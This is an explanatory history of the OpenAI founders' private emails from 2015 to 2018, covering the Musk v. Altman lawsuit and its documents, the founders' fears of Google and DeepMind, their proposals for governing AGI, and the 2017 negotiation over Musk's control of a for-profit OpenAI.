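# The OpenAI founders' private emails about who would control AGI, 2015–2018

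## The founders, the lawsuit and how the emails became public

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco. Between 2015 and 2018 four of its founders, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, emailed one another privately about why the laboratory should exist, who should own it and who would be in charge if it succeeded. Much of the correspondence is now public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and each side thought the emails helped its case.

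Success meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of the trial documents, describes the term as often vaguely defined. The Charter that OpenAI adopted in April 2018 defines it as AI that outdoes people at most economically valuable work. The founders took a while to settle on the word. Altman wrote of "the first general AI" in June 2015, Musk wrote of "strong AI" that November, and the launch announcement in December used "digital intelligence". By April 2016 Musk was asking the head of the chipmaker Nvidia for a computer to help develop "safe AGI".

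Two dangers recur in the emails. One is concentration of power, the risk that a few people who control powerful AI escape every check on them. The other is loss of control, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. The founders sometimes mixed the two. In January 2016, for example, Sutskever worried about an unscrupulous person building an unsafe AI.

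### The people in the emails

Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He and Altman were OpenAI's first co-chairs, and Musk was its largest early donor. Accounts differ on how much he gave. According to The Verge, his staff in August 2017 put his gifts at $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives $38 million for OpenAI's first years. In a March 2023 social media post, Musk said he had donated about $100 million.

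Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches start-ups, and he first planned the laboratory as an offshoot of it. Early emails call it "YC AI". Brockman had just left the payments company Stripe, where he was chief technology officer. He took the same post at OpenAI and did much of the early hiring. Sutskever was a research scientist at Google, and OpenAI wanted him to lead its research. On the morning of the launch, Musk was still asking Altman whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes".

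Four other people matter.

- **Shivon Zilis** carried messages between Musk and the other founders during the negotiations of 2017. OpenAI describes her as Musk's liaison; The Verge calls her his chief of staff. She later sat on OpenAI's board and had children with Musk. Several of the most informative documents are her summaries of what one side had told her about the other, so they are second-hand.
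- **Andrej Karpathy** was a researcher in OpenAI's founding team. Musk hired him away in June 2017 to direct Tesla's computer-vision work. When Karpathy wrote his assessment of OpenAI's finances in early 2018, he was Musk's employee.
- **Jared Birchall** managed Musk's family office, the private firm that looks after his money. He arranged the donations and the lease on OpenAI's building. In September 2017 he also sent Musk a tidied copy of a proposed cap table, which is a list of who owns what share of a company.
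- **Demis Hassabis** was co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind. He wrote only one of the emails that concern this history, but the founders mention him constantly, usually as "Demis".

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2010 to build general intelligence. Google bought it in 2014. In February 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games using only the screen image and the score. That October its Go program, AlphaGo, beat a professional player, though DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016. Google had a second AI group in California, Google Brain, where Sutskever worked. One very rich company therefore owned two of the strongest AI teams in the world. According to TIME (2026), Musk co-founded OpenAI because he was concerned that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires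 would control it.

### From the first proposal to the capped-profit company

The dates below come from the emails themselves, from The Verge's list and from a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit.

- **25 May 2015.** Altman asks Musk whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", so that someone other than Google gets there first.
- **24 June 2015.** Altman proposes a laboratory whose technology would belong to a foundation, with five people deciding the hard cases. Musk replies, "Agree on all".
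- **20 November 2015.** Altman plans a Delaware non-profit with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board. Musk would prefer an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it.
- **11 December 2015.** The founders announce OpenAI as a non-profit.
- **11 August 2017.** An OpenAI program beats the best human players at the one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk calls this "the triggering event" for the next step, and about six weeks of bargaining over a for-profit company follow.
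- **15 September 2017.** Musk registers a public benefit corporation for OpenAI. This is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the founders' shorthand for it is "B-corp".
- **20 September 2017.** Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, sends Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts" (the September 2017 letter, from here on). Musk breaks off the talks the same day.
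- **End of January 2018.** Musk tells the others that OpenAI will certainly fail against Google as things stand. He soon urges them to attach it to Tesla.
- **February 2018.** Musk leaves the board. The public explanation is a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work.
- **March 2019.** OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company inside the non-profit. Investors' returns have a limit, and anything above the limit goes to the non-profit.

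### The lawsuit and five releases of documents

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024 in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. He withdrew that suit in June and filed a new one on 5 August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The complaint changed several times, but its central claim remained that Musk had given money to a charity and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business. OpenAI regarded the suit as a tactic by a competitor, since Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused him of trying to damage it through press attacks, harassing legal claims and a sham bid for its assets.

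The documents came out in five main batches.

OpenAI was the first to publish any of the emails. On 5 March 2024, less than a week after Musk filed the state suit, it put a handful on its own website. It chose messages that suited its defence, including Musk's demands for far more money and the proposal to join OpenAI to Tesla.

The second batch came from Musk's lawyers. In November 2024 they filed a new version of the federal complaint and attached a much larger set of emails as exhibits, which are numbered documents that a party enters as evidence. They wanted to show that the founders had won Musk's money and the use of his name by promising a non-profit. They included the September 2017 letter even though Brockman and Sutskever worry in it about Musk's wish for control, presumably because it also questions Altman's motives.

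Most people who have read the emails have probably read them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the discussion forum LessWrong. Its compiler could not find all the messages in one readable place, so they combined the court exhibits with the emails from OpenAI's posts of March and December 2024 and arranged them by date. As a result, messages that opposing lawyers picked to prove opposite things read like one continuous conversation, and a gap of several months may mean only that neither side had a use for what the founders wrote in between.

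OpenAI published the third batch on 13 December 2024 under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk had just asked the court to block OpenAI's planned conversion into a for-profit company. OpenAI's reply added text messages between Brockman and Zilis and the registration record of Musk's 2017 corporation, with its own commentary between the documents.

The fourth release, in January 2026, centred on Brockman's private journal rather than on letters. Musk's lawyers had obtained the journal through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. They quoted pieces of it in a court filing as evidence that the others had hidden their plans from Musk. On 16 January OpenAI responded with longer extracts. *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints the filing's quotations in blue inside the surrounding text, so a reader can see what the lawyers had cut. In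 one case they had quoted Musk as wanting OpenAI to stay essentially philanthropic, but had dropped the rest of his sentence, where he talks about turning it into a B-corp or an ordinary company. OpenAI's criticism of that cut is fair, but its own version is also selective. One of its journal extracts has a gap in the middle, which the company marks with dots and does not explain.

The fifth batch came from the trial, from 29 April 2026 onwards, and was much broader than the earlier ones. It included tax returns, a lease, an investors' term sheet and a photograph of Nvidia's chief executive apparently delivering the computer. Lawyers for both sides chose the exhibits to prove or defeat the claims, and the court released them in instalments. The Verge summarised each one and put an asterisk beside those it thought important. For the history of the founders' ideas, the most useful additions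 are messages that never passed between the four of them, such as those in which Musk discussed the others with his own people, Zilis and Birchall. These were also the first documents that each side could challenge in open court, with several of the writers on the witness stand.

### What the black bars hid

The early releases had redactions, passages blacked out before publication. Two of them concealed the same man.

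On 2 January 2016 someone emailed Musk to congratulate him on a rocket landing and to warn him that OpenAI's enthusiasm for publishing its work openly could make AI more dangerous. Musk forwarded the email to the other three founders, and Sutskever's reply became one of the most quoted emails in the collection. The sender's name is redacted in the LessWrong compilation, but The Verge reported that Exhibit 516 from the trial identifies him as Hassabis.

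The second case is an email from December 2018, when Musk had left the board but still received updates. He told Altman and the others that without a dramatic change OpenAI had no chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google, and that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of "Demis". OpenAI blacked out that name when it published the email in March 2024, but it appears in Exhibit 853.

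Knowing the two names changes how the emails read. The 2016 warning came from the head of the laboratory that OpenAI's founders had set out to rival, who had a commercial reason to dislike their plan and possibly a sincere objection to it as well. With his name hidden, the warning could pass for the worry of an acquaintance. In the 2018 email, Musk meant one particular scientist, though a reader of the redacted version might have guessed that he meant a company or Google's founders.

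Other redactions remain in the published versions. Two passages are missing from a February 2016 email by Musk about DeepMind's progress, and a block of text is missing directly below Brockman's July 2017 plan to turn OpenAI first into a for-profit company and later into a government project. Musk also said that month that he would ask somebody at a gathering in Sun Valley for a donation, and OpenAI's post omits the person's name.

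### The verdict and the appeal

Shortly before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split it into two phases. The first would decide whether OpenAI was liable, and the second, if needed, would decide what it had to do or pay. She also limited the jury to an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. The jury would give her its opinion, but she would make the decision. Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and three weeks of testimony followed.

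On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Two of his claims, including the main one, breach of charitable trust, fell outside the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a case. A third claim depended on one of those two and failed with it, as Field (2026) reported for The Verge. The judge adopted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the claims. According to Fortune (2026), the deadline was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure. The verdict form contained only questions about timing.

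The correspondence probably still mattered to the result, but only as evidence of what Musk knew and when, which a deadline of this sort depends on. The exhibits show that people told him about OpenAI's plans many times. Altman sent him the term sheet for the new for-profit partnership in August 2018 and the draft announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk complained in public that Microsoft had in effect captured OpenAI. All of this happened more than three years before he first went to court. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and DW reported that she thought an appeal might be difficult because whether the suit was late was a question of fact.

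Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal. He said the judge had used the jury "as a fig leaf", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity and that the only open question was when. Reports from that week describe a plan to appeal. The Decoder (2026) used "appeals" in its headline, but its article reports only that Musk announced he would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Whether he has since filed is unconfirmed. Part of the case also remained open. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing for a possible second phase on competition law, which the judge's remarks about the number of rivals in the industry had made no easier to win.

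## Why the founders wanted a rival to Google and DeepMind

In the earliest message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, sent on the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman made the case to Musk for a new laboratory. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI and thought Y Combinator could get many of the roughly fifty best people in the field. Some kind of non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would be paid like start-up employees if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

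Altman's email gives two premises, that nobody can stop AI and that it would be better if Google did not develop it first. The argument for a new laboratory needed three more premises, which he did not write down.

- Whoever builds AGI first shapes what happens afterwards.
- A new laboratory can actually win, and will not merely add a competitor.
- The new laboratory will have better governance than Google.

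### Could anyone have stopped it?

Altman didn't explain why he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, but there were obvious reasons. Researchers published most of their work, several rich companies wanted the results, and no government was trying to halt the research. There was also little hardware to track, since, according to Sutskever, a university group could run experiments as large as Google's until about 2017.

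But stopping AI forever is much harder than delaying it or attaching conditions to it. Altman partly conceded this in the same email by promising to "aggressively support all regulation", which would be pointless if governments could not affect the outcome. By June he and Musk were discussing a public letter on regulation. Musk also testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI and raised the subject with "anyone and everyone", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

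The premise is also partly self-fulfilling, because anyone who is sure that AI will come regardless has a reason to build it, and every new builder makes its arrival more certain. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, criticizes a later version of the same reasoning, in which competition with China makes restraint among American companies almost impossible. The reviewer argues that nuclear non-proliferation treaties show cooperation is possible between countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. The comparison is limited, because software research is harder to inspect than uranium enrichment. Altman was probably right that nobody could stop AI outright in 2015, but it is much less clear that nobody could slow it.

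### Getting there first

Being first to build AGI matters more if AI then improves quickly. In a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, the leading laboratory could get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. If progress is gradual and competitors copy each advance, the first builder gets a lead and some money. The founders leaned towards expecting a hard takeoff. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that with enough funding they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

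Karpathy's January 2018 assessment suggests the opposite, at least for ideas. He wrote that others could re-implement any published algorithm almost immediately, and that algorithms did little without scale. On that view, a small laboratory such as OpenAI gains very little by having a good idea first, while a company that can afford enormous computers gains a lot.

In 2015, Altman argued that OpenAI could win through the quality of its people. Sutskever agreed, telling Musk in February 2016 that powerful ideas come from top people and that big computing clusters matter less. If they were right, a laboratory that hired enough of the fifty best people could beat a company a thousand times richer.

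DeepMind evidently thought people mattered too. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" and had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's largest conference. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later wrote that the founding team had offers of $175,000 each, and that the day after the launch OpenAI added $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Some had turned down far more, including one who had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. Their decision to join anyway is decent evidence for Altman's premise. On the afternoon of the launch, Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", and that he liked the odds.

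By December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering at zero. He was wrong. The *Book review* recounts that DeepMind underestimated the gains from scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. OpenAI led the field in 2022 with ChatGPT, but it relied on billions of dollars from Microsoft, a company about the same size as Google. That arrangement was quite different from what Altman proposed in May 2015.

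### Whether a rival makes the race worse

Hassabis had his own plan, which depended on OpenAI not existing. According to Mallaby, quoted in the *Book review*, Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build safe superintelligence as a single team. People sometimes compared this plan to the Manhattan Project. Altman had used the same comparison for OpenAI, apparently without noticing that two such projects would be in an arms race with each other.

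Mallaby writes that believers in the single team saw OpenAI's founding as "the Fall". Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX and listened to its plans. Hassabis was also angry because he believed they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

The objection is that competition puts laboratories under time pressure. A laboratory with no close competitor can spend six months testing a system before doing anything else. If a competitor is three months behind, the laboratory loses its lead by spending those six months, and each side has to guess how careful the other is being. According to the reviewer, for example, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby writes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had taken to ChatGPT,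 and Hassabis told him "This is wartime" five months later.

The founders replied that the alternative was a Google monopoly. Musk told the jury that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, 2026). In their emails, the founders usually wrote "counterweight", meaning a laboratory strong enough to stop Google and DeepMind from deciding alone how AGI is used. A monopolist may well choose to be slow and careful, but nobody else can force it to be, or replace it if it changes its mind.

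This is a good reply, but Musk overstated the monopoly. Facebook had its own AI laboratory and had offered more for DeepMind than Google did. That is why Altman doubted in October 2015 that Mark Zuckerberg would donate to the new project, as Field recounts in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Some sort of race was probably coming with or without OpenAI, which makes OpenAI less to blame for the race but also less necessary for keeping Google from total control.

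One careful laboratory, even one owned by Google, is better than two hurried ones if the main worry is losing control of AGI, but a second laboratory is worth some haste if the main worry is concentration of power. Altman did not weigh these dangers against each other in his May 2015 email.

In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". In the same message, he proposed an expansion that a competitor would probably have seen as racing. OpenAI would grow its staff from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and build custom chips and a massive data centre.

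Karpathy raised a different problem with Musk the same evening. He said a laboratory that cannot seriously compete but keeps publishing "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy its advances and apply them at scale. DeepMind had already used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to do parkour, which Sutskever reported in July 2017 among the good news of the week.

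Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable, but his reviewer is not convinced. OpenAI's founding very likely made the race start sooner, though how much sooner is unknown because it depends on what Facebook, Microsoft and the others would have done with the same scientists.

### Why Google in particular

Altman did not explain in his email what was wrong with Google. Musk gave his own explanation at the trial, which concerned Google's co-founder Larry Page. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that the two men talked in 2015, that Page predicted an AI utopia, and that Musk thought Page was not taking the risks seriously. Musk testified that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist", someone who favours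 humans over digital forms of life.

"The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" Musk told the court, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). He said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided it was an open-source non-profit. He also testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited Sutskever.

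If Page said this and meant it, Musk had an excellent reason to want a rival, because an ethics committee inside Google would be little reassurance if the man in charge did not mind human extinction. But this is Musk's memory of a private conversation eleven years earlier, and he told it in a lawsuit where it helped him to look like the founder who acted on principle. He did not make it up for the lawsuit, since Axios calls it an oft-told story.

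The published emails of 2015 never mention Page. They also weaken Musk's testimony that he "came up with the idea", because the first written proposal is Altman's. According to Roytburg, Musk and Altman had been discussing their fears for weeks, so the idea may have come up in conversation first. The quarrel with Page explains why Musk joined better than it explains why OpenAI was founded.

Musk may also have had a less flattering motive, having lost DeepMind to Google. He had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014, but it chose Google, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. He turned against Hassabis that year. The *Book review* quotes Mallaby's view that if Musk could not be the one to build AI, "he wanted nobody to do so". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt similarly told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about beating Google. Musk may still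 have sincerely feared Google after losing the bid. But the reviewer wonders whether he ever objected to corporate control of AI in general or only to Google's, given that he has since merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate.

### Who would decide

If the trouble with Google was who controlled it, OpenAI had to offer something better. Altman made three attempts in six months.

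In an email of 24 June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook. The person running the research team would probably not be one of them. Researchers would get shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. These are sensible ideas, and the last matters because scientists who get rich only if a system is released are poor judges of whether to release it.

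In October Altman proposed a separate safety board, which he called the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. The term presumably comes from missile silos, where two officers must turn separate keys to launch. He and Musk would be the first two members, and they might add three more over the next year. Field notes that Altman was asking Musk to commit $100 million in the same exchange. Musk, the largest donor, and Altman, who had asked him for the money, would therefore each have held half the votes on whether to release something dangerous, at least at first. Musk also thought governance was "critical", but the reason he gave was that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

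By 20 November Altman's plan no longer included the second key. He now wanted an ordinary board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, which would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require this board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The contracts were an improvement, because they would have bound the people most able to leave with the technology. The rest of the plan was a step back, because the people running the laboratory would also oversee it and choose the outsiders. Musk's reply, which OpenAI published in 2024 for other reasons, discusses Y Combinator's role and the staff's incentives but not the safety rule. It is unclear whether the final bylaws included the rule.

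A larger gap in both later proposals is that they cover only release. An AI system that its makers cannot control may do damage while they are still training or testing it. A laboratory that kept AGI to itself and used it to get rich or powerful would not be releasing anything, so the board would never have to vote. The June plan had covered how the technology would be used, but Altman dropped that part.

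He had also written in a June email that the mission was to use AI for "individual empowerment", the "distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Two paragraphs later, he proposed that five men from the American technology industry decide the hard cases. No public body would appoint them, and he did not specify how long they would serve, who could remove them or what would happen if they disagreed.

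Altman could fairly answer that somebody has to decide, that giving everyone a technology at once is reckless if it might be dangerous, and that five people with no financial stake in the outcome are better than a company with shareholders. This is a reasonable argument for having a board, but it does little to justify choosing these five people, since Gates, Omidyar, Moskovitz and Musk had all made their fortunes in the same industry and Altman's job was to fund it.

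In answers he drafted for *Wired* in March 2016, Brockman explained that spreading AI widely might be safe because many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. This only works if nobody has a much stronger system than everyone else. A board that can withhold the strongest system gives its own laboratory that advantage. The founders were therefore promising to share AI only until it became dangerous, and AGI was the system most likely to be too dangerous to share. In his draft of the launch announcement, Musk wrote of "the future desired by the sum of humanity", but nobody proposed a way to find out what that was.

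### The fear of DeepMind

From the autumn of 2015, the founders wrote less about Google and more about DeepMind. That November, Musk's first suggestion for the new lab's name was "Freemind". He liked it because it suggested AI that anyone could use, in contrast to DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman suggested "Axon" or something related to Alan Turing. Musk was open to a reference to Turing as long as it didn't remind people of the Turing test, which he thought sounded "too much like we are replacing humans".

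The ring comes from Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, where it corrupts anyone who wears it, including people who mean well, so the heroes destroy it. Musk wanted to build AGI first and give it away. Altman's boards were supposed to answer, more or less, whether that was possible.

In February 2016, a few weeks after DeepMind announced that its program had beaten a professional Go player, Musk put numbers on his fear of the company. He wrote that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" might not get past 50% in two to three years, but would likely pass 10%. He did not define the term, but presumably meant something like AGI. He pointed to DeepMind's resources but described no calculation. The estimate is a poor guide to what he thought would happen, because he wrote a sentence later that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them.

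Sutskever, the only AI scientist in the exchange, replied the same morning. Musk had suggested that the field was slow to work out "concepts" and that this did not sound very hard. Sutskever added that nobody knew how to make AI learn without labelled examples, carry knowledge from one task to another, or keep learning over a lifetime, and that work on language was going badly too. "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", he wrote. He did not dispute the percentages directly, but his reply suggests that he did not expect DeepMind to build AGI by 2019. DeepMind did not, which is consistent with a 10% chance but is some evidence against a chance near 50%.

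Two days later Brockman asked Musk how much to pay new recruits. Musk told him to go higher because he feared DeepMind would win. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress", he wrote, adding that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email that year he compared DeepMind to a team in the Super Bowl and OpenAI to the Puppy Bowl, a televised football game played by puppies. The website Digitpatrox, which quotes that email, also reports Brockman's testimony that Musk was "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis. The first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking at one dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

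The others also came to distrust Hassabis. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that Hassabis had originally created the Partnership on AI, an industry body meant to encourage cooperation, to draw attention away from OpenAI. In February 2018, around the time Musk told the others he was leaving the board, Zilis texted him that a good future was very unlikely unless somebody slowed Hassabis down. She said this was the only clearly good action she could see, and she thought Musk underrated his power to do it. Musk replied, "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way", and they agreed to talk by phone that evening.

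Zilis did not write how anyone would slow Hassabis down. One possibility was to hire him, which she suggested in another email to Musk from those years, quoted from the trial in *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026). She thought Hassabis was "just amoral" rather than immoral, and that spending time around Musk might make him think about humanity more. Hiring him would be an odd way to deal with a man who supposedly wanted to rule the world, which suggests that she did not quite believe the worst version of the story.

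In July 2018 she passed on rumours she had heard from Altman and another friend. Some people at DeepMind supposedly talked in private Twitter messages because they did not trust Hassabis not to read their email. Part of his inner group was said to meet in a London coffee shop without their phones.

### What the founders knew about Hassabis

Hassabis is an "absolutely huge" theme of the trial documents, as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* says, but they contain very little about anything he did. The coffee-shop story is at best third-hand, one of its two sources ran a competing laboratory, and both may have heard it from the same person. Even if true, it is evidence only that some employees feared their boss was prying. The "evil genius" label, which Musk also used, was based, according to Mallaby, on a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis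 had once worked on.

In the only email Hassabis wrote himself, from January 2016, he politely warned Musk that publishing everything might make AI more dangerous and asked for his counter-arguments. The email is consistent with either scheming or sincere worry about safety.

Musk knew more than he put in writing. He had invested in DeepMind and attended its safety meeting, and he described a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding as "extremely alarming". His phrase "one ring" also had some basis, because Hassabis did want one group to build superintelligence and expected to be at the centre of it. But Hassabis wanted this because he thought a lone team would be free to work carefully, and Musk's phrase presents that view about safety as a wish to rule. DeepMind's leaders had also worried about their owner. The *Book review* describes Mustafa Suleyman, Hassabis's co-founder, as the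 most eager of them to press Google to accept an ethics and safety board. None of the founders' emails compares such a board with Altman's proposals, although that comparison was the whole basis for thinking OpenAI would be in better hands.

The founders' better argument for a rival was that no single company or person should control AGI, which holds whatever Hassabis's character. The argument that Hassabis himself was evil was more useful for raising salaries and morale, but it implied that AGI would be safe with someone nicer in charge. The general argument also applies to whoever builds the rival. Brockman and Sutskever applied it to Musk in September 2017, when they agreed with him that Hassabis might create a dictatorship and then told him that he might create one too.

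## The 2017 negotiation over shares, board seats and the chief executive's job

From July to September 2017, the founders negotiated over a proposed for-profit OpenAI, which they hoped could raise far more money than a charity. Musk wanted to control it, at least at first. Brockman and Sutskever had this company in mind when they warned him that he might create a dictatorship.

"Control" in these talks meant shares, board seats, the chief executive's job and funding. Shareholders get a proportional part of any profit and can normally vote on who sits on the board. Directors make the largest decisions, such as whether to sell new shares, and they hire and dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive runs the company from day to day. Musk also had some control as a funder, because he was paying most of the existing non-profit's bills and could stop.

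These powers usually go together, but they don't have to. Someone with 60% of the shares and a quarter of the board seats gets most of the money, but can lose every board vote to someone who has few shares and most of the seats.

### Seven questions and one condition

On the last weekend of August, Brockman asked Zilis to talk a few things through, and Sutskever joined them. Just after midnight on Monday 28 August, Zilis sent Musk a summary that reduced the conversation to seven open questions. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the summary.

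1. Did Musk need absolute control at the start? The two men wondered about an override for cases where literally everyone else disagreed with him.
2. How long would his control last, and what would follow it?
3. How much time did he want to spend on the company, and how much could he spare?
4. What would he do with that time? They felt confident about software but not about hardware, and hoped he would help there.
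5. How should time relate to control? They would accept more of both or less of both, but not less time with more control.
6. How should the founders split the shares? Brockman's instinct was an equal split. Zilis told Musk that she disagreed, and that Brockman was open to other arguments.
7. How much should the company raise? They wanted much more than $100 million, because the data centre alone would cost that.

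Only the second question came with a condition that Zilis called non-negotiable. Brockman and Sutskever wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. More people had to share power over the company after the first two or three years, whatever happened to Brockman, Sutskever or Altman in the meantime.

They were therefore willing to let Musk have nearly full control for a while, probably because of the timing. In July, Sutskever had told Musk that in as little as four years there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm, and that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. If Musk's control ended in 2019 or 2020, it would end before AGI existed. Neither man gives this reason in the notes, but it fits both their positions.

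Zilis ended with terms she thought would satisfy them. Musk could have near full control if he worked five to ten hours a week. The override would require people besides the other three founders, and he would apparently drop to minority control after two or three years. Brockman and Sutskever would each own slightly more than a tenth of what Musk owned.

Musk answered seven minutes later. "This is very annoying," he wrote. He told her to encourage them to go start a company and added, "I've had enough."

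Zilis's notes are second-hand, and she wrote that she was not advocating anything in them. But she wrote the demands down within a day or two of hearing them, and she had little reason to invent demands that would annoy the man she worked for.

### The paused donations

Musk could also put pressure on the others through the non-profit's budget. Later that August, Birchall told Musk he had held off on the usual quarterly donation of $5 million and asked whether to keep holding it. Musk said yes, as Field reports. Birchall explained in another email that the payment had been ready to go when he heard that Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever "the funding would be on pause until they came to terms". The email came up during Birchall's testimony, according to The Verge's trial updates in *Here’s how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up* (Lawler, 2026).

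According to Wired's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, Brockman testified that Musk set a harsher condition at a meeting in late August, saying he would stop funding the non-profit until Brockman and Sutskever quit. Musk had recently given each of his co-founders a Tesla, and Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla in return. In TechCrunch's report, *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, the others told Musk that they would not give him the control he wanted. He thought in silence for several minutes, said "I decline", took the painting and asked when they would be leaving OpenAI. Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. Zilis phoned Brockman and Sutskever that night to say it was not over.

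In both accounts, Musk made the money depend on how the talks ended. Birchall wrote in his email that Musk would pay once they agreed on a plan, while Brockman remembered that he would pay once they had left. Birchall was writing at the time but had heard the story from someone else. Brockman was in the room, but he was a defendant when he described it almost nine years later.

Musk's funding gave him a lot of leverage. In a journal entry from November 2017, Brockman recorded Musk complaining that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash. OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs after Musk stopped donating, though Musk kept paying for the office until 2020. Musk testified that, as far as he knew, the end of his donations never caused OpenAI to miss a critical expense, which is consistent with Hoffman having paid instead.

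Musk defends the pause by saying he didn't want to pay for other people's start-up. He told the jury that if the others wanted to get rich, they should not "have me continue to fund a nonprofit and get rich off of that", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026). This defence is partly fair, because a donor owes nothing further to a charity whose staff may soon leave it for a company. But in August 2017 Musk was himself asking for most of that company's shares.

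Musk's pause in donations continued after the talks ended. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that Zilis returned in early October with Musk's terms for the non-profit. He wanted two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and a non-solicit agreement, which normally bars people who leave from recruiting their former colleagues. Brockman and Sutskever considered the terms but never agreed to them. If OpenAI's account is right, Musk was using his donations to seek board seats even after he had given up on the for-profit company.

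### A majority of the shares

On the evening of 4 September, Zilis and Brockman texted each other about Musk's latest terms. One of them wrote that "he sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60", which made it pointless to argue about a majority. OpenAI attributed the line to Zilis when it published the texts, but the LessWrong compilation attributes it to Brockman. The line is better evidence of Musk's demand if Zilis wrote it, because she was his go-between, whereas Brockman would have been giving his impression of someone he was negotiating with.

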